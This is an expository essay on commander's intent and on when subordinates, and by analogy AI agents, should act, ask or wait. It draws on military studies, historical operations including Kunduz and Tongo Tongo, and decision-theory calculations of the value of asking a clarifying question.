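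| It matches the expected action, and not by coincidence | 11 (34%) |
| It is within the intent, and not by coincidence | 14 (44%), plus any of the 15 rejected decisions that were within the intent |
| It is within the intent, for whatever reason | 17 (53%), plus any of those 15 |

The 15 rejected decisions are the main unknown. The researchers re-examined the matches and removed some, but Stewart would like to know whether any of these mismatches should have been accepted. Some surely shouldn't have been, since exposing the company's flank to attack or ignoring an event that threatens the battalion's main aim is hard to defend under any standard. The success rate under the looser standard is therefore probably higher than 34 per cent and certainly below 100, but the published results don't support a much narrower estimate.

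Shattuck and Woods partly agree with Stewart about what intent is for. They want a statement of intent to "illuminate and bound a Solution Space" through which subordinates can move freely, and they criticise statements that prescribe a single path. But they also want subordinates to decide as their superior would if the superior saw what they see, which comes closer to expecting one answer.

The stricter standard has some merit where units depend on each other, because an action within the intent can still surprise neighbouring units. Stewart accepts that similar decisions make coordination easier, but warns that demanding them may suppress subordinates' creativity. His standard seems fairer where little coordination is needed.

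### Later measurements

In a chapter of *Command Intent* (Stouffer and Farley, 2008), Stewart reviewed eight studies of how to measure shared intent. None of the others repeated Shattuck's exercise, but some tested the same ability in other ways.

During an Australian Army experiment in 2000, Peter Murphy asked a brigade commander and subordinate commanders to read one-sentence descriptions of unexpected events and independently rank four possible reactions by how well each suited the brigade commander's intent. The group was too small for a formal analysis. In some cases the subordinates agreed closely with their commander, but in one, three of them agreed with each other and not with the commander. Asking a colleague who has read the same order is a weak check, because both may have misread it in the same way.

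Andrew Leggatt tested over 100 people in a headquarters whose staff were spread across several countries. On each of four days, they judged whether six statements about the commander's intent were true or false and rated their confidence. The commander, a US Marine Corps major-general, had helped to word the statements. Staff in the countries where English was not the main language were significantly less accurate than the rest, but Leggatt found no difference in confidence. This is a problem for any rule that tells people to ask when in doubt, because the staff who most needed to ask felt no more doubt than the others.

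Teams organisationally closer to the commander did better, mainly because they were better at rejecting false statements. According to the chapter in Stouffer and Farley's volume, this may be because orders concentrate on what the commander wants. To recognise what the commander doesn't want, people have to rely on unwritten knowledge, and those who deal with the commander more often have more of it.

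Farrell's *Measuring Common Intent during Effects Based Planning* (2004) analysed answers from the same experiment. According to Stewart's account of the result, participants classified 70 per cent of the statements correctly and did about equally well on all four days. That is higher than Shattuck's figure, but guessing on true-or-false questions gets about half of them right, so someone who knew 40 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 70 per cent. Recognising a correct statement of intent is also easier than devising an action that serves it. Farrell reported a general view that the statements didn't sufficiently test the unspoken part of the intent.

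Better equipment doesn't necessarily help. In an American and Singaporean experiment described in the same chapter, some teams had basic command software and others had more sophisticated tools. The researchers expected the better-equipped teams to distinguish true from false statements more accurately, but those teams did worse. Stewart noted in 2008 that shared intent still had no validated measure, so nobody could say what score would be good enough.

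### What commanders put in writing

A subordinate can only read what the commander has supplied. In the early 1990s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues analysed 35 intent statements from US Army brigade and battalion exercises, and Klein proposed that such a statement has seven possible components. Applied to the river crossing, they might look like this:

| Klein's component | In the river-crossing example |
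|---|---|
| Purpose of the mission (higher-level goals) | Let the division cut the road before the enemy retreats along it |
| Mission objective (image of the desired outcome) | The brigade and its vehicles are across by noon |
| Plan sequence | One company takes the bridge, then the rest of the brigade follows |
| Rationale for the plan | The bridge is the fastest route for heavy vehicles |
| Key decisions | Whether to switch to another crossing if the bridge is lost |
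| Anti-goals (outcomes to avoid) | The brigade gets drawn into a fight for the town on the near bank |
| Constraints and considerations | Keep artillery fire away from the dam upstream |

If the bridge collapses, the plan sequence becomes useless, and the company commander most needs the purpose, the objective and the anti-goals. Of the 35 statements, 34 described the desired outcome, but only eight gave any higher-level goals and only five contained an anti-goal. More than a third of the text was about the plan, which already appears elsewhere in an order. Klein suspected that higher-level goals were scarce partly because the exercises didn't simulate the activities of a division or corps above the brigade.

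Commanders may know more about their intent than they write. A brigade commander preparing for an exercise in California wrote a long statement that told each subordinate unit what to do. When a battalion commander asked for clarification, the brigade commander replied that if this battalion got its job wrong, a neighbouring force would not be able to get through. That one-sentence reply explained the purpose of the battalion's task, which the written statement had failed to do.

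Surveys elsewhere suggest that officers value information that the American statements lacked. Murphy asked 76 Australian officers to rate the importance of Klein's components, with the mission objective split off as an eighth, and the purpose of the mission came third. Jules Molloy and colleagues asked 103 British service personnel, nearly all from the army, to list for themselves what a statement of intent should include, and purpose came fourth. Stewart ranked the components of the American statements by how often they appeared, and purpose came seventh out of eight. Anti-goals came last in both the Australian ratings and the American statements, and the British respondents produced no equivalent category.

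The comparison makes the Australians and the British look better than it should, because it sets their opinions against what Americans wrote under exercise conditions. Australian officers might also leave out the purpose when they have to finish an order by midnight. The officers all seem to underrate anti-goals, since Leggatt's participants differed mainly in how well they identified what the commander didn't want.

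In *United in Fact?*, the British officer Firth (2003) asked British and American officers at their staff colleges whether their task, their purpose or the intent they received from above mattered most to them as commanders. As Stewart reports the figures, 30 officers from each army answered. More than 80 per cent of the British chose the intent and none chose the task. Among the Americans, 40 per cent chose the intent, and the rest divided about equally between task and purpose. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, even in samples this small. Firth worried that without a strong sense of purpose "the task becomes a reason in itself", leaving an officer little room to adapt once the task no longer makes sense.

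But Stewart suggests that the two groups may have understood the word "intent" differently. If American statements of intent mostly repeat the plan, an American officer has less reason to rank them above the task. The survey is also more than twenty years old and predates the US Army's current manual.

### Teaching people to read intent

Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, tested whether the content of a statement of intent affects how accurately subordinates read it. They asked participants in a simulated law enforcement task to rank possible courses of action, then measured how closely each subordinate's ranking correlated with the commander's. This partly avoids Stewart's objection, since a subordinate who ranks the commander's first choice second still gets credit for being close. Some statements prescribed particular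 actions, while others gave the values by which to rank actions. When the mission changed unexpectedly, the statements of values produced closer agreement between subordinates and commander.

In the river example, a statement of values might be "Getting vehicles over by noon matters more than keeping the company together", which still helps after the bridge has collapsed. A manager could similarly tell an agent, "Keep this contract confidential, even if that makes it late". That instruction applies to both Jordans and any others the agent finds. However, the experiment used a simulated police task and measured agreement on a ranking, not success in the field.

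The tone of a statement may matter too. *Commander's Intent and Distributed Collaborating Teams* describes an experiment in which teams played a game after receiving one of two statements of intent. Teams whose statement expressed the goal authoritatively did better on measures of teamwork. This is only indirect evidence, because a team can work together well without understanding its commander's intent.

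Leaders can also use hypothetical situations to check whether subordinates have understood their intent, as Shattuck and Woods recommended. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014) built a training method on this idea, described in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, that uses a pocket-sized folding card. The leader describes a scenario and asks a "what if" question. Subordinates say what they would do and why, and the leader explains whether the answer and the reasoning fit the intent.

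One sample scenario starts from the intent "Mission first. People always." A deployed soldier is having marital problems but still performs well. A comrade returns from leave, reports seeing the soldier's wife flirting with other men in a bar, and asks whether to tell him. The leader can then change the facts, for example by supposing that the soldier is about to go on leave. The discussion is useful because nobody could work out the leader's answer from a four-word slogan.

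The researchers tried the method on 166 soldiers in 49 teams. After about 25 minutes of instruction, the teams discussed scenarios for 45 to 75 minutes. Subordinates' answers to a questionnaire then matched their leaders' answers significantly more closely than before, and two measures of team cohesion also rose significantly. Seventy per cent of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent. Average ratings for satisfaction, learning and usefulness were between 3.4 and 3.8 out of 5.

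The study had no control group, so the improvement might have come from an hour of any conversation, or from answering similar questions twice. Some of the teams were put together for the day, with a randomly chosen leader. A company that has served together for a year might gain less, because its members already know each other. Orvis and colleagues measured agreement straight after the discussion and, unlike Shattuck, did not test how the teams responded to an unforeseen event. Their results show that people can quickly come to agree more with a leader on paper, but not whether they would make better decisions when the leader is out of reach.

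## What happened when subordinates acted, asked or waited?

Real operations test whether subordinates can act on intent when the outcome matters, though without an experiment's controls. Each of the five below began with an order that was unclear, stopped fitting the situation, or needed someone's approval. Subordinates acted without contact in the first, held back in the second, waited for permission in the third, asked questions in the fourth, and recommended a different course in the fifth.

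### Sicily, 1943: acting without contact

On the night of 9 July 1943, about 3,400 American paratroopers under Colonel James Gavin jumped into Sicily ahead of the Allied landings. They had orders to seize high ground and a road junction inland from the port of Gela, to keep enemy reserves away from the beaches. Strong winds and navigation errors scattered them across the south of the island. Gavin landed with a handful of men and at first didn't know where he was.

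The purpose of the operation was still clear, but the paratroopers did not know where they or their units were, or whether anyone had reached the road junction. They had nobody to ask. Small groups cut telephone lines, ambushed vehicles and blocked whatever roads they found. On 11 July Gavin gathered the men he could and held a ridge on the road to Gela against German tanks.

Kurt Student, who had commanded Germany's airborne forces, said after the war that the paratroopers had kept a German armoured division from driving the landings back into the sea. But naval guns and the infantry near the beaches also fought that division, so nobody can say how much the scattered groups of paratroopers contributed. Their commanders' intent was also unusually easy to serve, because almost anything that delayed German troops was useful. A company that has to get a brigade's vehicles across a river by noon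 has far fewer ways to do what its commander wants.

### Gettysburg, 1863: a discretionary order

On the afternoon of 1 July 1863, Confederate troops drove Union forces through Gettysburg and onto Cemetery Hill. The Confederate commander, Robert E. Lee, sent an order to Richard Ewell, who had led his corps for only about a month. Lee wrote in his report on the campaign that he had told Ewell to take the hill "if he found it practicable", but to avoid a general engagement until the rest of the army arrived.

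The two halves of the order conflicted, since attacking the hill might well start a general engagement. Lee had seen the Union retreat and wanted to exploit it. Ewell was closer, and knew that his men were tired and disorganised and that one of his three divisions was still on the road. Neither man knew how many Union troops were on or near the hill. Ewell asked for support from the neighbouring corps. Lee replied that afternoon that he had none to give, and did not change the order. Ewell waited for his third division, which arrived late in the day, and did not attack the hill that evening.

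The Union army held the hill and won the battle. No official investigation followed, but several Confederate officers later blamed Ewell, and some claimed that his predecessor, Stonewall Jackson, would have taken the hill. Historians still disagree about whether Ewell could have taken it with the troops he had.

Ewell asked about resources, but he could also have asked whether Lee cared more about gaining the hill or avoiding a larger battle. Only Lee knew that, and the answer would have helped Ewell even without reinforcements.

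### Bihac, 1994: approval that came too late

In March 1994 French peacekeepers near Bihac came under fire from a Serb gun and asked for close air support, an air attack on forces fighting troops nearby. NATO had aircraft available, but the mission's rules required the United Nations to agree too, and that decision belonged to a civilian envoy, Yasushi Akashi. The request took hours to go through the approval process. By then the chance to strike had gone, and no aircraft fired. The US Air Force cites the incident in its doctrine to warn against withholding authority.

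It was clear what the troops wanted and why, but they lacked permission, and the man who could give it was far from the gun. The United Nations had a serious reason for keeping the decision, because an air strike could have drawn the peacekeepers into the war. But the gun crew could stop firing or move in minutes, so approval that took hours was as useless as a refusal. Designing such a procedure in practice means refusing permission in every emergency that ends before the procedure does.

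### Kunduz, 2015: questions that did not remove the error

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130U gunship destroyed a Doctors Without Borders (Médecins Sans Frontières) hospital in Kunduz, an Afghan city the Taliban had captured days earlier. Subordinates' questions were answered within seconds. Hickman (2015), in *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres*, reconstructed the attack from interviews and the aircraft's recordings.

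US special forces in the city were supporting an Afghan unit that planned to clear an intelligence-service building. The American ground commander spoke to the aircraft through an air controller, a soldier trained to direct air strikes. Neither could see the building, which was about 500 metres away. They relied on coordinates and descriptions from Afghan partners, partly through an interpreter, without telling the aircrew.

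The aircrew also lacked information, having taken off 69 minutes early without the usual briefing or any chart of protected sites. A headquarters emailed them material showing the hospital's location, but an equipment failure kept the aircraft from receiving email, and nobody checked that the message had arrived. At least 35 other people had received the hospital's coordinates by email before the strike. After avoiding a threat from the ground, the aircraft circled at a distance that made its sensors less accurate, and the controller's coordinates seemed to lead to an empty field. The crew searched nearby and mistook the hospital, a large compound about 300 metres away, for the target.

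They then asked a series of questions:

| What the crew asked | Answer | Why the mistake survived |
|---|---|---|
| Is the large compound 300 metres from the coordinates the objective? | Yes, after about 15 seconds | The people answering could not see the compound and did not have its coordinates |
| What does the objective look like, and which side is the gate on? | It has an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side | The hospital had a covered gate on the north side, while the real target's only vehicle gate was on the south |
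| What does "softening the target" mean? | After 30 seconds: destroy targets of opportunity that may impede the partner force | The crew found this vague, discussed it among themselves, and did not ask again |
| Which rules permit the strike? | Self-defence, including defence of partner forces | The Afghan unit was not under attack |
| Is the target the large T-shaped building? | Yes | The question supplied the description that the controller then confirmed |

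The crew came closest to discovering the mistake just before the second question. The aircraft had moved directly overhead, where its sensors were more accurate, and when the sensor operator entered the coordinates again, they led to a different building, which was the real target. He told the others that he wanted to be completely sure before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator asked the controller for a fuller description and told him that the coordinates had led to an open field, but not that they now led to another building. The controller, who had just said he was very confident in the coordinates, therefore had no reason to suspect that the crew were looking somewhere else.

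After the answer about the gate, the crew settled on the hospital. One of them later wrote that they had known "with 100% certainty" they were looking at the objective. The sensor operator had been right to doubt, but asking the question ended the doubt without correcting the error.

The aircrew could also have told the ground commander where the Afghan convoy was. He heard gunfire and concluded that the enemy had pinned the convoy down near its objective, but it was at the airfield, nine kilometres from the objective, and one of the aircraft's sensors had been following it. The crew opened fire on the hospital at 2.08 a.m., after watching it for 68 minutes without seeing a hostile act. Less than a minute earlier, they had sent the compound's coordinates to a headquarters, which did not acknowledge the message.

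Hospital staff began calling American officials at about 2.19. One headquarters asked the crew whether their fire had affected the trauma centre "to the south" of the target. The crew replied that all of it had landed in and around the T-shaped building or its compound. Both sides were honest, but the headquarters mistakenly believed that the hospital and the target were different places. The firing stopped at about 2.38, after messages passed through several levels of command. U.S. Central Command's *Oct 3 2015 Kunduz Trauma Center Strike. CENTCOM Summary Memo* judges that the steps personnel took during those 19 minutes were inadequate. Hickman counted at least 30 dead, and Doctors Without Borders (2016) counted 42.

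Hickman concluded that the strike violated the rules of engagement and that both commanders had a duty to find out that the site was protected, and the means to do so. The aircraft's commander also had a duty to clarify the ground commander's intent when it clearly suggested an unauthorised use of force. Hickman listed the controller's non-standard vocabulary and the navigator's leading phrasing among the causes of the mistake. He thought that giving the ground commander the compound's coordinates could have revealed the mismatch.

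He also criticised the higher headquarters for failing to state a clear intent or issue mission orders for recapturing the city. The ground commander had received guidance by telephone and in one video conference. General John Campbell, who had ordered the investigation, approved the findings on the strike itself but rejected most of the broader ones as unrelated to its immediate cause. A clear statement of intent might have ruled out the attack on these grounds, but it wouldn't have helped the crew identify the building they were looking at.

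A useful message might have been "Your coordinates now fall on a different building from the one we have been watching. Here are the coordinates of both." It would have given the ground commander the reason for the doubt and made it easy to say no. An agent can make the navigator's mistake on a much smaller task. If it asks the manager, "Shall I send the contract to Jordan at this address?", a manager who has forgotten that there are two Jordans will probably say yes.

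### Tongo Tongo, 2017: a recommendation overruled

Two years later, a US special forces captain in Niger told his superiors that he would rather turn back. US Army doctrine encourages such reports when there is time to make them. His superiors ordered him to go ahead.

On 3 October 2017 the captain's team and its Nigerien partners left their base at Ouallam to find a leader of a local Islamic State affiliate. According to U.S. Africa Command's *Executive Summary (EXSUM) of Army Regulation (AR) 15-6 Investigation Findings* (2020), the captain and the acting company-level commander had described this mission inaccurately in their plan, so the battalion-level commander in Chad didn't know its real purpose. The team didn't find the man, but a surveillance aircraft then tracked him to a camp near the Malian border, and the battalion-level commander ordered a raid. A second American team and its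 own Nigerien partners would arrive by helicopter and attack, and the captain's team would support them.

That supporting role was ambiguous. The planners held a video conference without the captain, whose convoy was already driving north. According to U.S. Africa Command's *Army Regulation (AR) 15-6 Investigation Findings* (2020), the battalion-level commander considered the captain's team a reserve, while team members believed they were to set up a position to the south. The final written plan did not describe either role.

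Then the second team turned back because headwinds had used up the helicopters' fuel. The captain's team, which had just reached its waiting position, received orders to carry out the raid itself. This meant driving another 25 kilometres over difficult terrain in the dark, with Nigerien soldiers who had been awake for more than 18 hours. The captain expressed a "preference" for returning to base. An officer passed this up the chain of command, and superiors ordered the team to go ahead. The team had arrived at 10.54 p.m. and set off again at about 1.30 a.m., so the exchange and the planning together took less than three hours.

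Nobody drew up a new risk assessment for the changed mission. The team had gone almost 24 hours with little rest. It had no reserve and no plan for evacuating casualties, and the surveillance aircraft lacked the fuel to cover the team on its journey home.

The camp was empty when the team arrived. On the way back the Nigerien soldiers needed water, so the convoy stopped at the village of Tongo Tongo. More than 100 fighters ambushed the convoy at 11.40 a.m., just after it left the village. Four American and four Nigerien soldiers died.

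Accounts differ on how firmly the captain objected. According to ABC7's *Pentagon's claims of rogue Green Berets challenged in ABC News documentary*, he objected repeatedly, and people who spoke to him that night confirmed it. His company commander, Alan Van Saun, found this hard to reconcile with the idea that the captain had been on an unauthorised mission to kill the same man. The strength of his objections also affects how much blame falls on his superiors, because they could overrule a preference without much thought, but repeated objections should have made them re-examine the plan's weak points.

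U.S. Africa Command (2020) attributed the deaths to a combination of many factors, with the enemy attack as the immediate cause. The investigators' chart of these factors includes the decisions to send the team on alone and to halt in the ambush zone, and the team's fatigue and lack of joint training. General Thomas Waldhauser, the command's head, approved the finding but warned that the chart might misrepresent how much each factor mattered.

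The investigators also found three conflicting tables showing which commander could approve which kind of mission. They concluded that commanders have a duty to seek clarification when directives are unclear, and Waldhauser agreed. But the acting company-level commander saw no reason to ask. He relied on a table that his superiors had never authorised, and wrongly believed that he could approve the original mission. Waldhauser concluded that the approval failures were not the immediate cause of the ambush, and that the right level of command had approved the later raid.

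### What armies collect

Armies also publish collections of cases, mostly to teach. The Centre for Army Leadership volume has 16 chapters on operations, from the Gulf War of 1991 to the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. They cover hurricane relief in the Caribbean and the response to Covid-19 in Britain as well as combat, and the contributors range from a sergeant to retired generals. In the foreword, Major General Zac Stenning says these accounts show how and why mission command is fundamental to the army's future success.

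*Mission Command in the 21st Century* (Finney and Klug, 2016) combines essays with cases such as a riot at a Bosnian bridge and the American armoured advance into Baghdad in 2003. Not all the cases are victories, and one covers an Afghan observation post that insurgents overran in 2009. In the foreword, Lieutenant General Robert Brown says the examples "highlight the effectiveness of mission command" and deserve imitation. But Finney and Klug say they produced the book because they saw several signs that the army as a whole neither fully understood mission command nor practised it to its fullest extent.

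These books can show an officer what good initiative looks like and how experienced people explain it, but not how often it works, because the editors chose the cases for what they teach. Suppose 1,000 subordinates act on inferred intent, another 1,000 ask first, and 700 in each group succeed. An editor looking for 16 good examples of initiative has 700 to choose from, and readers of the resulting book can't tell that asking worked just as often.

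Official investigations are selective in the opposite direction, because armies usually open them after something has gone badly wrong. They rarely cover a crew that asked questions and then hit the right building. Counting how often asking failed in these investigations would therefore make it look worse than it is.

Reviews at training centres avoid part of this problem. Observers accompany units through mock battles and discuss the results with them afterwards, whether the unit did well or badly. They also know where the opposing force was, which no commander at Gettysburg did. If they recorded every time a subordinate asked, acted or waited, they could compare the results. Recording only the most instructive moments brings back the selection problem, and even a complete record would come from exercises, where mistakes do much less harm.

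### Judging a decision by its result

People tend to rate the same decision more highly when it turns out well, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. In experiments Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, participants read about decisions, many of them medical, and their outcomes. They judged the thinking behind a decision to be better after a success than after a failure, even though the decision-maker had known the same things in both cases.

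It affects all five operations. If German tanks had broken through Gavin's ridge, military historians might call his improvised stand a reckless use of scattered troops. If Ewell had attacked Cemetery Hill and lost a division, they might fault him for ignoring the instruction to avoid a general engagement.

In Kunduz, for example, the ground force had directed 13 strikes under rules for self-defence earlier in the week of the hospital strike. Hickman counted a review of those earlier strikes among the clearest evidence that commanders misunderstood their authority to use force. The misunderstanding had therefore existed for days, but it received this much attention only after the aircraft destroyed a hospital.

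A diagram in Brown's foreword could help reviewers judge decisions more fairly. It shows the commander's intent as a box with the commander's ideal solution at its centre. A subordinate's solution can fall anywhere in the box, as under Stewart's looser standard, and Brown describes its distance from the centre as a risk the commander accepts. A reviewer could place a decision on this diagram before learning how it turned out, using only what the subordinate knew at the time.

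Even a fair reviewer can't observe what would have happened under the other choice. If the team in Niger had turned back when the captain wanted to, it would probably not have been in Tongo Tongo late the next morning. But that doesn't prove the order was wrong when the commander gave it. He couldn't have known that more than 100 fighters would attack the convoy on its way home, and the team might have met them on another road. Sending the team on without a new risk assessment is easier to criticise, because the team's exhaustion and the missing evacuation plan could have been discovered before it left, and both would have been faults even if everyone had come home.

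Cases are much better evidence of how decisions go wrong than of how often they do. The Kunduz recordings are especially valuable because they captured the crew's questions, answers and doubts before anyone knew the result. Most of the other accounts rely on people's memories of what they thought before a disaster or a victory. One well-recorded case is enough to show that asking and getting a prompt, confident answer does not necessarily make a subordinate safer than guessing. The Kunduz crew received several such answers, all from people who could not see the building.

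## When is a question worth its cost?

The aircrew at Kunduz asked questions and got answers that didn't help. Even a question that gets a good answer wastes time if the person who asked would have done the same thing without it. Decision theory, which studies how to choose under uncertainty, covers both cases with one measure, called the value of information. It is the improvement a decision-maker can expect from learning something before choosing, compared with choosing now.

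The arithmetic is simplest with a single decision-maker and an answerer who wants the same outcome, such as an agent and the manager it works for. (If their aims differ, the answerer may shade the truth, and a party can even do better by knowing less.)

### What an answer is worth

Raiffa and Schlaifer developed this measure in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) for people who can run a test or survey before they decide. In one of their examples, a clinic director must choose between an old drug and a new one. Suppose the director would keep the old drug if forced to choose today. Learning the new drug's true cure rate is worth nothing if the director would still keep the old drug, but if the director would switch, it is worth the extra patients the new drug cures. The true rate is unknown beforehand, so Raiffa and Schlaifer average these values over the possible rates, weighting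 each by its probability. They call the result the expected value of perfect information.

A real drug trial gives imperfect information, and they value that information in much the same way. For each possible result, they calculate how much better the director's best choice would be than the choice made without the trial, then average these gains. Subtracting the cost of the trial gives the expected net gain, and the trial is worth running if that is positive.

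The expected value of perfect information is also the most that any combination of questions, searches and tests can be worth, because it equals the expected loss from choosing now instead of with full knowledge. If the burden of even the least burdensome question exceeds that value, the decision-maker can stop calculating and act.

### Two readings and a perfect answer

The same reasoning gives a threshold for asking. Let p be the chance that the agent's best reading of an instruction is right, G the gain if it is, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the full cost of asking, including any delay. Assume that there are only two readings and that the principal's answer is always right. The two options then yield, on average:

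- Acting: pG − (1 − p)L
- Asking: G − c

Asking is better when (1 − p)(G + L) is greater than c. The left-hand side is the expected value of perfect information. With probability p, the answer confirms what the agent was going to do and is worth nothing. Otherwise it replaces a loss of L with a gain of G. Solving for p gives the ask threshold:

**Ask when p < 1 − c/(G + L).**

In the case of the manager who wants a contract sent to Jordan, the agent is 95 per cent sure that the manager means the Jordan at the client firm. Interrupting the manager once counts as a loss of 1 unit, and getting the contract to the right Jordan counts as a gain of 10. Sharing a revocable link with the wrong Jordan is a loss of 2 units, while emailing the wrong Jordan a confidential attachment is a loss of 190.

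| | Revocable link (L = 2) | Email attachment (L = 190) |
|---|---|---|
| Average result of acting | 9.4 | 0 |
| Average result of asking | 9 | 9 |
| Most that an answer can be worth | 0.6 | 10 |
| Ask threshold | 0.917 | 0.995 |

The agent should share the link without asking, but ask before sending the email. If it sent 20 such emails, each time 95 per cent sure, it would on average guess right 19 times and wrong once. The correct guesses would gain 190 units in total, and the wrong one would cancel that gain.

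### When the answer may be wrong

Managers misremember, misread questions and reply from their phones. Suppose the answer is right with probability q. If the agent follows it, the contract reaches the right Jordan with probability q instead of p, so the agent should ask only when:

**(q − p)(G + L) > c**

If q is lower than p, the agent's own evidence outweighs a contrary answer. The agent would send the contract to the same Jordan whatever the manager replied, so the question has no value. The question also has no value if q equals p.

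If the manager is right 99 per cent of the time, asking about the email is worth 0.04 × 200, or 8 units, well above the 1 unit lost by asking. If the manager is right only 95.5 per cent of the time, the question breaks even.

The rule treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad, but they may not be. Sending the contract to the colleague in finance by mistake might do only 5 units of harm, because the contract stays inside the company, while sending it to the client by mistake does 190. If the agent were 90 per cent sure the user meant the client and had to choose without asking, emailing the client would yield −10 on average and emailing finance −3.5, so it would be safer to act on the less likely reading.

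The rule also assumes that the answerer's mistakes are independent of the agent's. They aren't if the manager approves whichever Jordan the agent proposes, much as the controller at Kunduz confirmed the crew's description of the building. The manager's answers will then be right 95 per cent of the time, because the agent's guesses are. This makes q equal to p, so the questions never catch a mistake even though the answers are usually right. An answerer's usefulness depends on the chance of being right when the agent is wrong.

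### Stopping as a third option

So far we have assumed that the agent must send the contract to somebody. If it can also wait, with no gain or loss, acting is better than waiting only when p is greater than L/(G + L). This threshold is about 0.17 for the link and exactly 0.95 for the email. An agent that is 95 per cent sure and can't reach the manager therefore has no reason to prefer emailing to waiting, and one that is 90 per cent sure should not send the email.

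The option to halt also makes a second opinion more useful. Suppose the manager is away, but a colleague can say which Jordan is meant and is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the agent. This colleague adds nothing under the earlier rule, but becomes useful if the agent emails the contract only when the colleague agrees and halts otherwise. Both are right 90.25 per cent of the time and both are wrong 0.25 per cent of the time, so asking yields 0.9025 × 10 − 0.0025 × 190 − 1, or 7.55 units. Acting or halting without asking yields zero. If the two disagree, the agent should hold the email, even though it still doesn't know which Jordan is right.

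This result depends heavily on the two opinions being independent. A colleague who has read the same misleading email thread may well make the same mistake.

### The cost of waiting

The cost c includes the time spent waiting for a reply. If an interruption adds 1 unit to c and each hour of waiting adds 0.5, then c is 7 for a question that the manager answers after 12 hours. The ask threshold for the email falls from 0.995 to 0.965, so the agent should still ask. For the link, it falls to about 0.42. The more likely of two readings always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the agent should never wait overnight for an answer about the link.

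If the opportunity will be gone before the reply arrives, as happened at Bihac, the answer is useless, and the agent has to either act or stop.

An answer can also lose value when an agent keeps working while it is uncertain, because some of that work may rest on a guess. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a clarification is worth at most its initial value multiplied by the share of the work that doesn't yet depend on the missing information. If 60 per cent of an agent's steps so far rest on a guess about the format of a report, learning the right format is worth at most 40 per cent of its initial value.

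The researchers tested this by removing information from instructions and supplying it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the steps that the agent needed when it had complete instructions. They counted an agent as successful if at least one of three attempts worked. On one set of tool-using tasks, these were the success rates:

| When the information arrived | What to produce (goal) | Which data to use (input) |
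|---|---|---|
| At 10% of the steps | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Information about the goal lost most of its value between 10 and 30 per cent of the way through a task. The researchers conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway, but by 30 per cent its advantage over no information was only three percentage points. Differences of that size mean little, because each kind of information was tested on only 5 to 28 combinations of task and model.

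The figure of 0.25 would be odd for an ideal decision-maker, who could always ignore a late answer and finish the job as before. If the drop is real, the agents probably made their earlier work worse by trying to revise it. The value of a question therefore also depends on how well the agent can use the answer.

### Looking things up, reporting and undoing

A search is worth its cost under the same conditions as a question, but usually costs much less. The table compares several options for an agent that is 95 per cent sure which Jordan the manager means. The figures for searching and reporting are illustrative.

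| What the agent does | Assumption | Link | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | | 9.4 | 0 |
| Asks the manager | The answer is always right | 9 | 9 |
| Searches past emails, then acts or asks if still unsure | The search costs 0.1 and settles the matter 80 per cent of the time | 9.78 | 9.7 |
| Reports and proceeds | The report costs 0.3, and the manager stops and corrects a wrong guess 90 per cent of the time | 9.64 | 8.7 |

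The agent should search first in both cases, even though asking the manager about the link isn't worthwhile. If there is nothing to search, the agent should act on its guess about the link and report it, but ask about the email. A report takes less of the manager's time than a question because it needs no reply when the guess is right. But a manager who misses one report in ten will leave some wrong guesses uncorrected, and with the email those would do too much harm.

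Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compare the value of asking with the value of acting, including what the assistant learns if the user corrects it. To calculate the value of acting, they take its immediate value, add the expected gain from acting again after a correction, and subtract the burden of the correction on the user.

If the manager always notices when the wrong Jordan has the link, the mistake gets corrected and the right Jordan gets the contract. The mistake still subtracts 2 units and the manager's work to correct it subtracts 1 more, but a wrong guess now ends with a gain of 7 instead of a loss of 2. The ask threshold for the link therefore falls from 0.917 to 0.667. The lower threshold applies only if the manager finds out about the mistake, so the agent has to say what it did.

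### Why reducing uncertainty isn't enough

An agent could ask whichever question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communications, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a question's expected information gain is the number of bits its answer removes on average.

At 95 per cent confidence, asking "Which Jordan?" removes about 0.29 bits of uncertainty. Suppose the agent also doesn't know whether the contract is a renewal or a new deal, and thinks both equally likely. Asking about that would remove a full bit. But if the same Jordan handles both kinds, the answer wouldn't change what the agent does, so its value is zero. An agent that chose questions by information gain would still ask about the contract rather than Jordan. Information gain also fails to distinguish the link from the email.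 The question about Jordan removes 0.29 bits in both cases, although the answer is worth 0.6 units in one and 10 in the other.

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, objected in a 1966 paper that a measure built only from probabilities can't show how much an uncertainty matters to someone making a decision. He noted that if losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, Shannon's theory assigns them the same amount of information. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted the paper in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

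Howard's main example is a company bidding for a contract, which it wins if it bids less than every rival. The company doesn't know what the work will cost it or what the lowest rival bid will be. Its cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Its best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96, or about 0.28.

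Howard then supposes that a clairvoyant offers to reveal one of these numbers. If the company learned its own cost, its expected profit would rise by only 1/96, while learning the rival bid would raise it by 27/96. The rival bid has only twice the range, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much because the company can then win by bidding just below it, or stay out if the price is too low. Knowing its own cost helps the company avoid unprofitable bids but doesn't tell it whether it will win.

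### Horvitz's two thresholds

The manager in the Jordan example has definitely asked for something, but software often has to decide whether the user wants anything at all. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, analysed this choice for LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, then did nothing, asked the user, or drafted an appointment.

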